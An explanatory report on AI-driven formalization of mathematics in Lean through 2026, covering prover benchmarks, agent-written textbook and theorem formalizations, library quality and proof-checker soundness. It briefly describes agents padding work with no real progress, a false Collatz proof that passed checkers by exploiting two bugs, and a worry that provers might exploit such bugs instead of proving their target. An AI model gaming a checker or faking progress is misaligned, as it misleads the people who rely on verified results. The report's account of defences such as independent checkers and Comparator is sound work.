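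Later work strengthens the case for simple loops. Moalla and colleagues tried five of the Erdős problems with the same Gemini model, using a simple loop that works longer on a single attempt. It succeeded 82.5 percent of the time at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76 percent at $317 for the full Nexus system. But the simple loop failed all sixteen attempts at the problem about digits, so Nexus still had an advantage there.

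### General models in late 2026

The change since 2024 is clearest on competition problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, in the loop built by Moalla and colleagues, solved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad for about $8 each. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of a collection of 672 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Specialised provers have improved too. One of them, AxiomProver, solved 8 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam during the competition, according to *About* by Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) later credits it with all 12.

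Competition problems use elementary concepts that mathlib covers well, so they no longer separate the best provers. In June 2026, Lean FRO launched Lean Eval, a public benchmark of harder theorems. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* asks for problems that contributors can state mostly with existing mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup. The problems should preferably have a published solution in ordinary mathematics, but the organizers hoped that most would be too hard for the public models available at launch. Solutions have to be correct, but they don't have to be readable or reusable.

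Some solutions are very long. In July 2026, somebody submitted a 1.2-million-line proof that a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points is false. AI produced the proof with human involvement, and it is almost two-thirds as long as mathlib was when Baanen and colleagues measured it in 2025.

AutoformBench, from November 2026, tests models on theorems that mathlib does not directly cover. Arnal and colleagues chose 341 such theorems from 24 advanced sources and gave nine general models a budget of up to $200 per theorem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved 281, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, proved 211. Of the 341 theorems, 129 were proved by all nine models and 59 by none.

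Many models stopped too early. Of 1,369 failed runs, 1,327 ended because the model gave up and 42 because it had spent its budget. The researchers told any model that gave up before spending a tenth of its budget to continue. Without that rule, Gemini 3.7 Flash would have proved 138 theorems rather than 179, though the rule made no difference for three models.

On open problems, success is still rare. Moalla and colleagues tried 236 formal statements listed as open and settled eight.

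### How much does the library itself help?

The best evidence comes from experiments that take tools away from a prover. Arnal and colleagues did this on their 72 theorems:

| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 36 to 38 | 43 to 44 |
| All except the Loogle search engine | 35 | 44 |
| All except the two ways of running Lean | 1 | 4 |
| Reading and editing files only | 1 | 1 |

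Removing the ability to run Lean severely hurt the provers' performance, while removing the search engine made almost no difference. Models also do poorly when they get one attempt at a proof and no tools. On 230 of the theorems, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 6 this way, compared with 163 in the full loop.

Without the search engine, GPT-5.6 Sol read files directly about eight times as often as before, so it was still finding lemmas in mathlib, but less conveniently. Moalla and colleagues removed all the search tools, along with a tool for testing fragments and another for inspecting definitions, but Lean still compiled every edit. The number of solved problems fell from 69 to 49 out of 100 on Putnam problems, and from 63 to 49 out of 100 on advanced algebra. Restoring any one search tool, or the tool for testing fragments, recovered most of the loss. Looking things up therefore helps considerably,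 but we can't tell from these figures how much of the benefit comes from search and how much from quick testing.

An earlier study of AxProverBase found that library search was the system's least useful part. Moalla and colleagues point out that AxProverBase allows only one round of tool calls before the model must write a complete proof again. A model that can search, try a lemma and search again makes better use of the same library.

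All these provers still had mathlib installed. Measuring what the library contributes would require running the same prover with parts of mathlib removed, which neither study did. The evidence on coverage is indirect. Tsoukalas and colleagues observe that their successes are concentrated in areas where mathlib is mature, such as combinatorics and number theory. They add that problems in these areas often break up into manageable pieces, which would make them easier for a prover regardless of mathlib's coverage.

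AutoformBench shows in more detail what provers do when the library lacks the theory they need. Of GPT-6 Astra's 281 successful solutions, 73.3 percent introduced new definitions and 92.9 percent introduced new lemmas. About 94 percent of the code that the proofs depended on was in this supporting material rather than in the proofs of the required statements. The median solution needed 300 lines. Fewer models could prove the theorems with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.84). This fits the idea that missing theory makes a theorem hard to prove, though a theorem can also need a long proof because the mathematics is difficult.

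Another experiment helps distinguish these explanations. The models normally had access to the textbook, including its proof of the theorem. When Arnal and colleagues removed the book, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 204 to 200 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 136 to 133. Neither difference was statistically significant. The models apparently knew most of the mathematics already but lacked the Lean code to express it.

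A gap in the library need not stop a prover, but filling it takes a lot of work. For Bézout's theorem, about how many points two algebraic curves have in common, Claude Opus 5 wrote 442 lines in the standard loop and stopped before finishing the proof's central algebra. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same model wrote 1,740 lines and completed it. Each problem in AutoformBench has a separate workspace, so this work benefits only one theorem. The new code can also pass Lean's checks without being general or tidy enough for mathlib. Arnal and colleagues propose testing next whether agents can notice when several results need the same missing theory, and build it once for all of them.

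## How did machines come to translate whole theories into Lean?

In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues had a language model translate competition problems from ordinary mathematical English into Isabelle. Their paper, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, reported that 25.3 percent of the translations were perfect. Each problem was short and self-contained, and the model had to translate only the question, not a proof.

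By late 2026, groups of AI agents had translated whole textbooks into Lean, including the definitions and proofs. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues trace this change through three generations of systems in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026). Early systems used models trained specially for formalization, which translated isolated statements and supplied training material such as AlphaProof's 80 million problems. Then general coding agents such as Claude Code began to work through longer texts, one agent at a time. The newest systems run many of these agents on the same code.

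Longer texts are harder to translate because their parts depend on each other. A competition problem uses concepts that mathlib already has, whereas a textbook chapter may introduce ten new definitions and use them throughout. If an agent mistranslates one definition, the later results that use it are about the wrong concept.

### From a text to a plan

Suppose a textbook defines a "double" as a number of the form k + k. It proves that the sum of two doubles is a double, and that any multiple of a double is a double. It concludes that if a and b are doubles, so is a × c + b. An autoformalization system might start by writing this:

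```
def IsDouble (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem double_add (a b : Nat) (ha : IsDouble a) (hb : IsDouble b) :
    IsDouble (a + b) := by
  sorry

theorem double_mul (a c : Nat) (ha : IsDouble a) : IsDouble (a * c) := by
  sorry

theorem double_mix (a b c : Nat) (ha : IsDouble a) (hb : IsDouble b) :
    IsDouble (a * c + b) :=
  double_add (a * c) b (double_mul a c ha) hb
```

The definition comes first because every statement uses it. The last theorem already has a proof, which cites the two lemmas. Lean accepts the file but warns that the lemmas' proofs are missing, which shows that the plan will work if the lemmas are true. Neither lemma depends on the other, so two agents can prove them at the same time, each using the loop of compiling and repairing described in the previous section. For a whole book, the plan is a graph of thousands of statements, with a link from each result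 to whatever its proof uses.

Wesley Pegden, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) that strong agents in his early experiments often got a single buried definition wrong, which undermined all the results they were supposed to formalize. The system he built, Trellis, therefore has agents write the definitions and statements before any proofs. Trellis works out which definitions affect the meaning of the paper's main theorems, and a person approves those. Agents can't change them afterwards without asking for approval again.

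Pegden's agents also tended to produce work that made no progress on the proof. In one experiment they spent about 150 rounds renaming and repackaging the same unproved assumption, until the file ran to thousands of lines. AlphaProof Nexus had a similar problem with lemmas that restated the goal. In Trellis, an agent that can't prove a step has to break it into smaller ones and write an ordinary English proof for them. Other agents then check that the new steps are correct and that they add real detail.

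Pegden tried the system on a new paper about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network can get before certain patterns become unavoidable. The plan grew from 48 definitions and statements to 156 during proving, and the run produced 12,854 lines of Lean. It took about two days, used 35 percent of one week's allowance on a ChatGPT Pro subscription, and finished three days after the paper appeared online. Formalizing an earlier paper had taken two weeks, while Pegden was still changing the system, and a person had to direct another agent through the final repairs.

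Gloeckle and colleagues organized their agents more like a team of programmers. "Sketchers" translate a chapter's definitions and statements and leave the proofs as `sorry`, and "provers" fill them in. One reviewing agent checks that each contribution's statements match the book, and another checks its naming, documentation and general code quality. A contribution enters the shared code only if both approve it and the whole project still compiles.

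These agents communicate through a shared list of problems that any of them can add to. A prover might report that a definition is only a placeholder, or that the plan requires a false lemma. Some agents search the code for duplicates, and others check progress on the book's main results so that the group does not drift into side issues. The researchers had first tried a simpler scheme, in which one agent wrote all the statements and supervised a prover for each. This scheme could handle a short paper or a chapter, but one agent could not keep track of anything longer.

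### The large translations of 2026

Gloeckle and colleagues chose a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics with more than 500 pages. Its proofs were complete, and it built on material in mathlib without repeating much of it. In one week in early 2026, 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 130,000 lines of Lean, which covered all 340 target definitions and theorems. This cost around $100,000, or $200 per page, which the researchers estimate is no more than the salaries of a team of human experts. People still had to restart the system several times because of technical problems, and to change the agents' instructions partway through so that the agents would remove material the book did not need.

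The same group at Meta later formalized 26 textbooks in about 500,000 lines. Its agents commonly fail by repeating the same proof strategy or by giving up as soon as they find that some background theory is missing (Meta, 2026). According to *AIProver*, the Meta team considers human involvement essential.

The startup Math, Inc. has applied its agent, Gauss, to projects that mathematicians had already planned. In early 2026, Gauss completed a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions, and then of the corresponding theorem in 24 dimensions. Mathematicians had begun the eight-dimensional project and written out its structure, so Gauss did not have to plan the proof from scratch. According to *AIProver*, experts also built and repeatedly refined the software around the model.

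Fermat's Last Theorem was a much larger job. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard has led a community effort to formalize a proof since 2024, and the work was expected to take years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized a proof in 11 days. The run started on August 7, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

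Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of mathlib. (Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, gives about 14 million, but Anthropic's own figure is 13 million.) The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Anthropic does not give a price, but the agents produced about six billion tokens of output, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

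The first attempts failed. After some early progress, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me rescued the effort. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the experiment, had built this platform with collaborators at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind it, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents used this tree to decide what to prove next. Prove2Me also keeps each theorem's statement in a separate file from its proof, which speeds up compilation, and stores an English description of each statement so that agents can find and reuse it.

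Anthropic says the only mathematical input from people was an occasional high-level instruction from Peng, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. *AIProver* describes a larger human role, saying that mathematicians supplied the target statements and stayed involved. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Peng's instructions contained no proofs, but telling the agents which large theorem to finish next is useful mathematical help. The agents also followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's published exposition of Wiles's proof, so they had the overall argument from the start.

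Buzzard called the result extraordinary. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that it shows what formalization can now do but teaches us nothing about mathematics. Nobody doubted the theorem. His own project is reportedly continuing because it takes a different route through the literature.

The Fermat run used far more computing than most mathematicians could pay for, but smaller projects may not need that much. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together through Prove2Me and finished in three days.

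In November 2026, the startup Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the entire Stacks Project, an online text on algebraic geometry and the algebra it needs. Johan de Jong of Columbia University started the text in 2005, and many mathematicians have extended it. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. The company gave the agents a loose hierarchy and let them find their own tasks. At first, one of its Lean experts taught them what good code looks like, and Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, says they later developed taste of their own. This is the company's description of its own product, so an outside review of the code would be useful.

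Line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics these projects cover. The Stacks formalization has about 2,100 lines per page of text, compared with about 260 for the combinatorics textbook. Some of the difference must come from the subject, because algebraic geometry needs more background that mathlib lacks, but some may come from wordier code. The 13 million lines for Fermat also include boilerplate repeated from file to file.

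All these projects started from a text in which mathematicians had already written the definitions and proofs. Agents filled in many missing steps, but the text gave them the statements to prove and a rough argument for each. Interpretability has no equivalent of the Stacks Project, so even an AI system that translates well would have little to translate.

### Is code that compiles a library?

The definition of `IsDouble` above is correct, and agents could easily prove both lemmas. Lean would accept the proofs, but the code would still be a poor addition to mathlib, which already has the same concept under the name `Even`, defined for any system with addition and not only for natural numbers. Someone who searches for facts about even numbers would not find `double_add`. Tactics such as `simp` match lemmas to a goal by how the goal is written, so they would not apply mathlib's lemmas about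 `Even` to a goal about `IsDouble`.

Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, looked for problems of this kind in a real project. They chose a theorem in algebraic geometry by Alexander Grothendieck, which states that a space's cohomology groups, a kind of algebraic invariant, are zero above the space's dimension. They wrote the Lean statement themselves, using only mathlib's definitions, and gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. The proof took nine days of work and came to about 5,000 lines. One of the two, an expert on Lean and mathlib, then spent a week reviewing it as if it were meant for a library.

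The agent had written 62 definitions, and the reviewer considered only one of them well made. It was a version for closed sets of a construction that Mathlib already had for open sets, and the agent probably copied the existing design. Most of the others fitted only the proof at hand. For example, the agent defined a certain kind of finitely generated object only for abelian groups on a topological space, although the idea applies much more widely. Another definition only named the inequality "n is less than the dimension of X".

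If a definition is too narrow, later users have to do the same kind of translation as they would between two rival definitions of a group. Ilin and Nugent point out that translating can be harder than starting again, in which case the original formalization is of little use to those users.

They then turned the review into a checklist and had agents work through it for two weeks. The agents handled specific requests well. For example, the agents removed an unnecessary assumption from several theorems. In other places, the original agent had proved only "if x = 0 then y = 0" because that was all it needed, and the new agents proved that x and y are always equal, even when this meant rewriting a lot of code. But apart from a few artificial changes, they did not find further improvements of this kind on their own, and their definitions got no better.

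The agents also struggled when the request was broad. The reviewer had asked for a general set of lemmas about cohomology, so that later proofs would not have to unfold its definition. The agents produced a file of almost 800 lines, mostly by adding a new lemma whenever a proof needed one. A human designer would have looked for a few important properties from which the rest follow. The agents handled the dimension of a space, a simpler concept, better.

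This evidence involves only one theorem, a single reviewer who was also an author, and the models of spring 2026. Still, the difficulty seems to be common. The first next step Meta lists after its 26 textbooks is turning the generated code into reusable infrastructure in the style of mathlib.

### Can agents organize a library themselves?

There is also evidence that agents can do this work, at least within a project. Gloeckle and colleagues describe agents that reorganized files to remove duplication and replaced a proof strategy with one that needed fewer assumptions. In another case, the agents replaced a placeholder with the true definition and adapted all the proofs that relied on it. Each change involved several definitions, lemmas or theorems rather than a repair to a single proof.

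The Fermat proof is further evidence, because its later theorems depend on a lot of code that agents wrote earlier. Buzzard, who knows both the theorem and mathlib well, concluded from it that such code is now "robust enough to be built upon". Axiom's agents also had to make thousands of pages of definitions fit together, and Hong says the company was not sure they could.

But agents working on one project share a plan and build what it requires. A library also has to suit people who didn't help write it and want to prove something else. A definition can support 29,500 theorems toward a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and still be wrong for the next project. The best test would be to give unrelated projects access to the code and see whether they use its definitions or write their own.

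The answer may also depend on who the users are. Ilin and Nugent accept that code with too many narrow lemmas can be useful in a large collection that agents search, because an agent can go through hundreds of near-duplicates without tiring. A mathematician would find it much harder to learn the subject from the same collection. So even if agents become the main users, mathematicians might want a smaller library that people can read.

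### The pressure on mathlib's reviewers

Mathlib's growth has been roughly linear in recent years, according to Gloeckle and colleagues, and large areas of mathematics are still missing. In January 2026 it had perfectoid spaces but no definition of the Bessel function, which physicists use all the time, because nobody had got around to adding it. AI could fill such gaps quickly, but it can write code much faster than mathlib's reviewers can read it.

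In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the Lean blogger thequantummilkman sees AI tools as one reason for the growing number of open contributions, but admits to having found no statistics that track this number over time. Maintainers do report more spam. In February 2026, someone asked about AI-written code in the Lean chat room. Commelin (2026), a mathlib maintainer who helped formalize perfectoid spaces, replied in a personal capacity that such code is too easy to generate and that it is not clear why people should spend time reviewing it. He thought mathlib would risk its reputation for quality if it adopted AI-written code in bulk before other projects had tested it in use.

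AI could also do some of the reviewing. Ilin and Nugent mention that Xie and colleagues (2026) have tested whether models can judge if a proposed change is ready to enter mathlib. Readiness is harder to judge than whether the code compiles, because even experienced reviewers can disagree about how general a definition should be.

### Separate homes for AI-written mathematics

Commelin and Kim Morrison have proposed putting AI-written mathematics in a separate library called "merely true". Lean would check the proofs, and the library would automatically accept any contribution that compiled without `sorry` or added axioms. Nobody would review contributions for generality, duplication or documentation. Contributors would have to be identifiable people or organizations, and they could rewrite or delete each other's work.

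Maintenance would be equally relaxed. Each time mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete the files that no longer compiled and leave interested agents to repair and restore them. The blogger likes the proposal but worries that large parts of the library would regularly disappear. They would rather replace each broken proof with `sorry` and have an AI try to repair it.

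They also suggest measuring quality partly with a formula, which could combine code length, the number of linter warnings and compile time. The library would accept only changes that improved the score. They expect that the "optimal" code would be strange in unforeseen ways and that people would have to keep adjusting the formula. Some goals also conflict. For instance, a short proof may break more easily when the library changes, and users would disagree about whether to favor brevity or robustness.

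*lean-pool* describes Lean Pool, a collection of outside projects, as meeting a standard between mathlib's and mere correctness. Lean Pool relies on linters and the judgment of language models where mathlib relies on human reviewers.

Tau Ceti is a more ambitious project to build a single connected library in which AI systems write all the mathematics. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are supporting its early development. People decide what the library should cover, in roadmaps that other people review, and they write the standards for code review. The AI systems review each other's contributions. They are instructed to look for definitions that do not match the mathematics, statements that are vacuously true, and work that only moves a difficulty somewhere else. They also assess generality, naming and reuse. A single contribution can add at most 3,000 lines.

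Contributors to Tau Ceti follow mathlib's design decisions and update their code as mathlib changes, but they do not submit anything to mathlib. Mathlib contributors may take material from Tau Ceti, improve it and propose it under the usual review. The organizers aim only for correct, reusable code and leave the job of making mathematics clear and well organized for human readers to mathlib.

They also say that nobody should trust an AI-written definition at first. They expect trust to grow as contributors prove more theorems using each definition and connect it to other parts of mathematics, because a wrong definition would probably cause problems somewhere in that work. Mathematicians come to trust ordinary published results in much the same way.

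Palomar, which Morrison launched in August 2026 according to Lean FRO, is for finished proofs rather than library code. It is a registry of Lean projects that stay in their own repositories, with a fixed snapshot of each, and works rather like a preprint server. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, that people who aren't Lean experts find it hard to tell whether a repository really proves what its authors claim. Palomar's template for contributors keeps the statement in a short file that a reader can check, separate from the proof, which may be enormous.

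Tau Ceti already has a few users. In late August 2026, the *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, listed nine packages that depended on the library. Several came from people close to the project. Two were versions of the same algebra library, Hex, and another was Lean FRO's benchmark, Lean Eval. Use by projects with no connection to Tau Ceti's organizers would be better evidence that AI systems can write a library for other people to use.

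## What does a passed Lean check establish?

Hardly anyone will ever read the millions of lines of Lean behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem or the translation of the Stacks Project. People rely on Lean's check instead. How much they can conclude from it depends on four questions:

- Does the checker accept only valid proofs?
- Which axioms does the proof rest on?
- Does the formal statement say what people mean by the informal one? This is the question of statement fidelity.
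- If there is also an ordinary paper, does it give the same argument as the code?

Programs can do nearly all of the work of vetting the proof checker and the axioms a proof uses, but a person who knows the subject has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. A passed check also doesn't establish that the paper's argument is right, even when the theorem is true.

### Statements that mean something else

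Because Lean gives values to expressions that textbooks leave undefined, 1 − 2 = 0 for natural numbers, and 1/0 = 0. These conventions don't lead to contradictions. The rule that (a/b) × b = a, for example, still requires b to be nonzero. But they can change the meaning of a statement:

```
theorem has_solution : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

In Lean, you can prove that 1/x = 0 for some fraction x. Ordinary mathematics has no such fraction, but Lean accepts x = 0 because its mathematics library defines 1/0 as 0. Such conventions can also make a true claim false. For integers, a − b + b always equals a, but if you declare a and b as natural numbers in Lean, 1 − 2 is 0, so 1 − 2 + 2 = 2.

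A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions are impossible. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean accepts this short "proof" of it:

```
theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (h₀ : 0 < n) (h₁ : n % 2 = 0)
    (h₂ : 0 < 2 - n) :
    ∃ p q : Nat, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The assumptions should be that n is positive, n is even, and n − 2 is positive, but the last one has 2 − n by mistake. Only 0 and 1 make 2 − n positive, and the other two assumptions exclude them. The tactic `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, finds the contradiction, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The proof is valid, but the theorem doesn't apply to any number. Asking for an example that satisfies all the assumptions can catch this kind of error. Someone who tried n = 4 would have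 to prove that 0 < 0, which is false.

The mistake may also be in a definition that the statement uses. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a Lean formalization of a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis and stressed that it contained no `sorry`. Michael Rothgang replied by quoting a comment in the code that described its zeta function as a stub, or placeholder. Even if the kernel accepts a theorem about this placeholder, the theorem doesn't establish anything about the actual zeta function.

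### Which axioms a proof uses

Lean accepts an axiom without proof, and anyone can add one:

```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem solved : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

The kernel accepts `solved` because it follows from the axiom `shortcut`. The command `#print axioms solved` reveals `shortcut` by listing every axiom the proof depends on, including those used in its lemmas. A `sorry` in a lemma also appears in the list.

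Proofs based on mathlib normally use at most three standard axioms. One axiom makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets mathematicians build new objects by treating some old ones as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. Few mathematicians would object to any of them. The blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, from the company noze, warns about tactics that hand part of the verification to Lean's compiler. Anyone who relies on a proof that uses these tactics has to trust much more code than the kernel.

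### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A fault in the kernel could let Lean accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The Lean developers repaired such a fault in July 2026, after a false result about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd.

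On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

The kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of type definition. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which every statement follows. According to Leonardo de Moura's account of the incident, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. A new version of Lean came out the same day.

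De Moura describes the problem as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Someone writing proofs in the usual way could not have triggered it by accident, because another part of Lean would have caught the bad definition. Triggering it required a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

Nanoda made the check that the kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both flaws. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, which was already fixed in the newest version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

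De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. Lean's release notes (2026) for the repaired version give the same advice. A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, also had the kernel's bug, because the relevant part was ported from the official code. Adding checkers therefore helps less if they share code or ideas. Lean's developers later fixed another soundness bug in Lean. Nanoda also accepted the false proof that used this bug, but the developers believe lean4lean was not affected.

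AI models made such bugs easier to find. A few days before the Collatz bug was revealed, the developers fixed a different one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.32.1. In September, the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) listed three more found in adversarial testing with AI. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

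### Checkers with a correctness proof

Breitner (2026), a Lean developer who reviewed the July repair, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people began to worry that provers might exploit such bugs instead of proving what they were asked to prove. He considers the worry theoretical so far, because he has not seen an AI agent try this without being told to. Still, he thought the only real solution was a checker proven never to accept a false statement.

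Carneiro had been working on such a proof for lean4lean for years, but it wasn't finished. On July 30, Breitner asked Claude to try something easier, a checker that would translate each of its steps into set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and justify the step there. This would guarantee each proof the checker accepted, but it would not prove that the checker was always right. After a few weeks, the checker could handle a sizeable part of mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. Breitner gave up on it and used some of its ideas in con-leche, which has a correctness proof for the program itself.

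The correctness proof for con-leche relies on set theory being consistent. It covers Lean's logic as well as programming errors in the checker. It does not cover the computer that runs con-leche, which is one reason to use other checkers too.

The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* page compares 36 Lean checkers on a 112.1-million-line file containing all of mathlib. Twenty-five accepted it, taking between about a minute and almost an hour. Some of the others crashed or ran out of time. Several of the 36 are variants of one another, so there are fewer than 25 independent confirmations.

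### Checking the Riemann Hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary proof. In the note, which Mint (2026) quotes, he admits that he has not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. The code was too long to read, so confidence in the proof depended on automatic checks and on whether the Lean statement correctly expressed the Riemann Hypothesis.

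The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another complex number. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would reveal a great deal about how the primes are distributed. Mathlib already had a formal version. With its conditions in a different order, it amounts to this:

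```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Textbooks leave the zeta function undefined at 1 because it grows without bound nearby, but the function must have a value there in Lean. The statement excludes 1 because, if that value were 0, 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the hypothesis would fail for a reason unrelated to primes. Lean treats the `1 / 2` as a real number because `s.re` is one. With natural numbers, division rounds down, so `1 / 2` would be 0.

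A reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the theory behind it and the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis about 20 months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to suit a proof that did not yet exist. Loeffler and Stoll also used the theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A seriously wrong definition would probably have caused trouble in proofs like this.

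The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing full confidence in the proof. They had applied four criteria from a November 12 blog post: the statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical copies of the exported proof.

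A theorem called `riemannHypothesis` might not prove the Riemann Hypothesis, because 17 million lines of code could include a second definition with the same name or a program that changes how Lean displays things. The community therefore wrote a short file that imports only mathlib and contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. They then used a tool called Comparator to check that Alpöge's theorem had exactly this statement. A separate comparison tool in con-leche gave the same result.

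Comparator also protects against code that interferes with the check. Lean files can run programs while they compile, so a malicious file might tamper with the kernel. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the tool uses one program to restrict what the code can do and another to export the finished proof to a file. The export contains no code to run, and several kernels can check it. This doesn't protect against every kernel bug. The false Collatz proof could survive the export, and Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.33.0 list another bug of this kind.

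*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026), logs the checks that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran with Claude Code. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. He also confirmed that his copy of mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. Nanoda accepted the export of about 62 gigabytes in 28 minutes on a large machine, and con-leche took just over three minutes.

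Two of the checkers did not accept the proof at first. Lean4lean reached its step limit in five files, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one type in the proof, but the newest version accepted the proof. Neither initial result is evidence against the proof. Nanoda and con-leche read the exported file, while lean4lean read the compiled code, so an error in the export tool could not explain why all three accepted it.

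Sutherland also tested whether he could use the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). This is a good test of the definitions, because an error in mathlib's zeta function would probably break the connection to those statements. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

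Alpöge's code also proves a more general result, the analogous claim for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Some people use the name "generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for claims about a much larger class of functions, which this proof does not cover, so readers again need the exact statement, not just the name, to know what was proved.

### What the Clay Institute has yet to decide

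The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The prize's rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science. As of early December, the institute had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

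The rules would impose the same wait on a short paper that every expert had read, so the delay is not evidence of a mistake in the proof. They also require acceptance by a whole community, which no Lean check can supply, and it is not clear how much that acceptance depends on understanding the argument. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was delighted that someone had solved the problem but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. He noted that nobody fully understands the proof yet.

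### When the paper and the code disagree

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to another of the Clay Institute's problems. The problem is whether smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always exist or can break down. OpenAI's models produced a 166-page paper arguing that they can break down. Unlike Alpöge, OpenAI therefore published a paper that could differ from the Lean formalization it released.

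Outside confirmation took longer than for the Riemann Hypothesis. The institute's description of the problem has four alternatives, labelled A to D, and in the last two, solutions can break down. Someone had to check that OpenAI's formal statements matched these. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by September 20 that anyone outside the company had checked this, or had independently compiled the code and examined its axioms.

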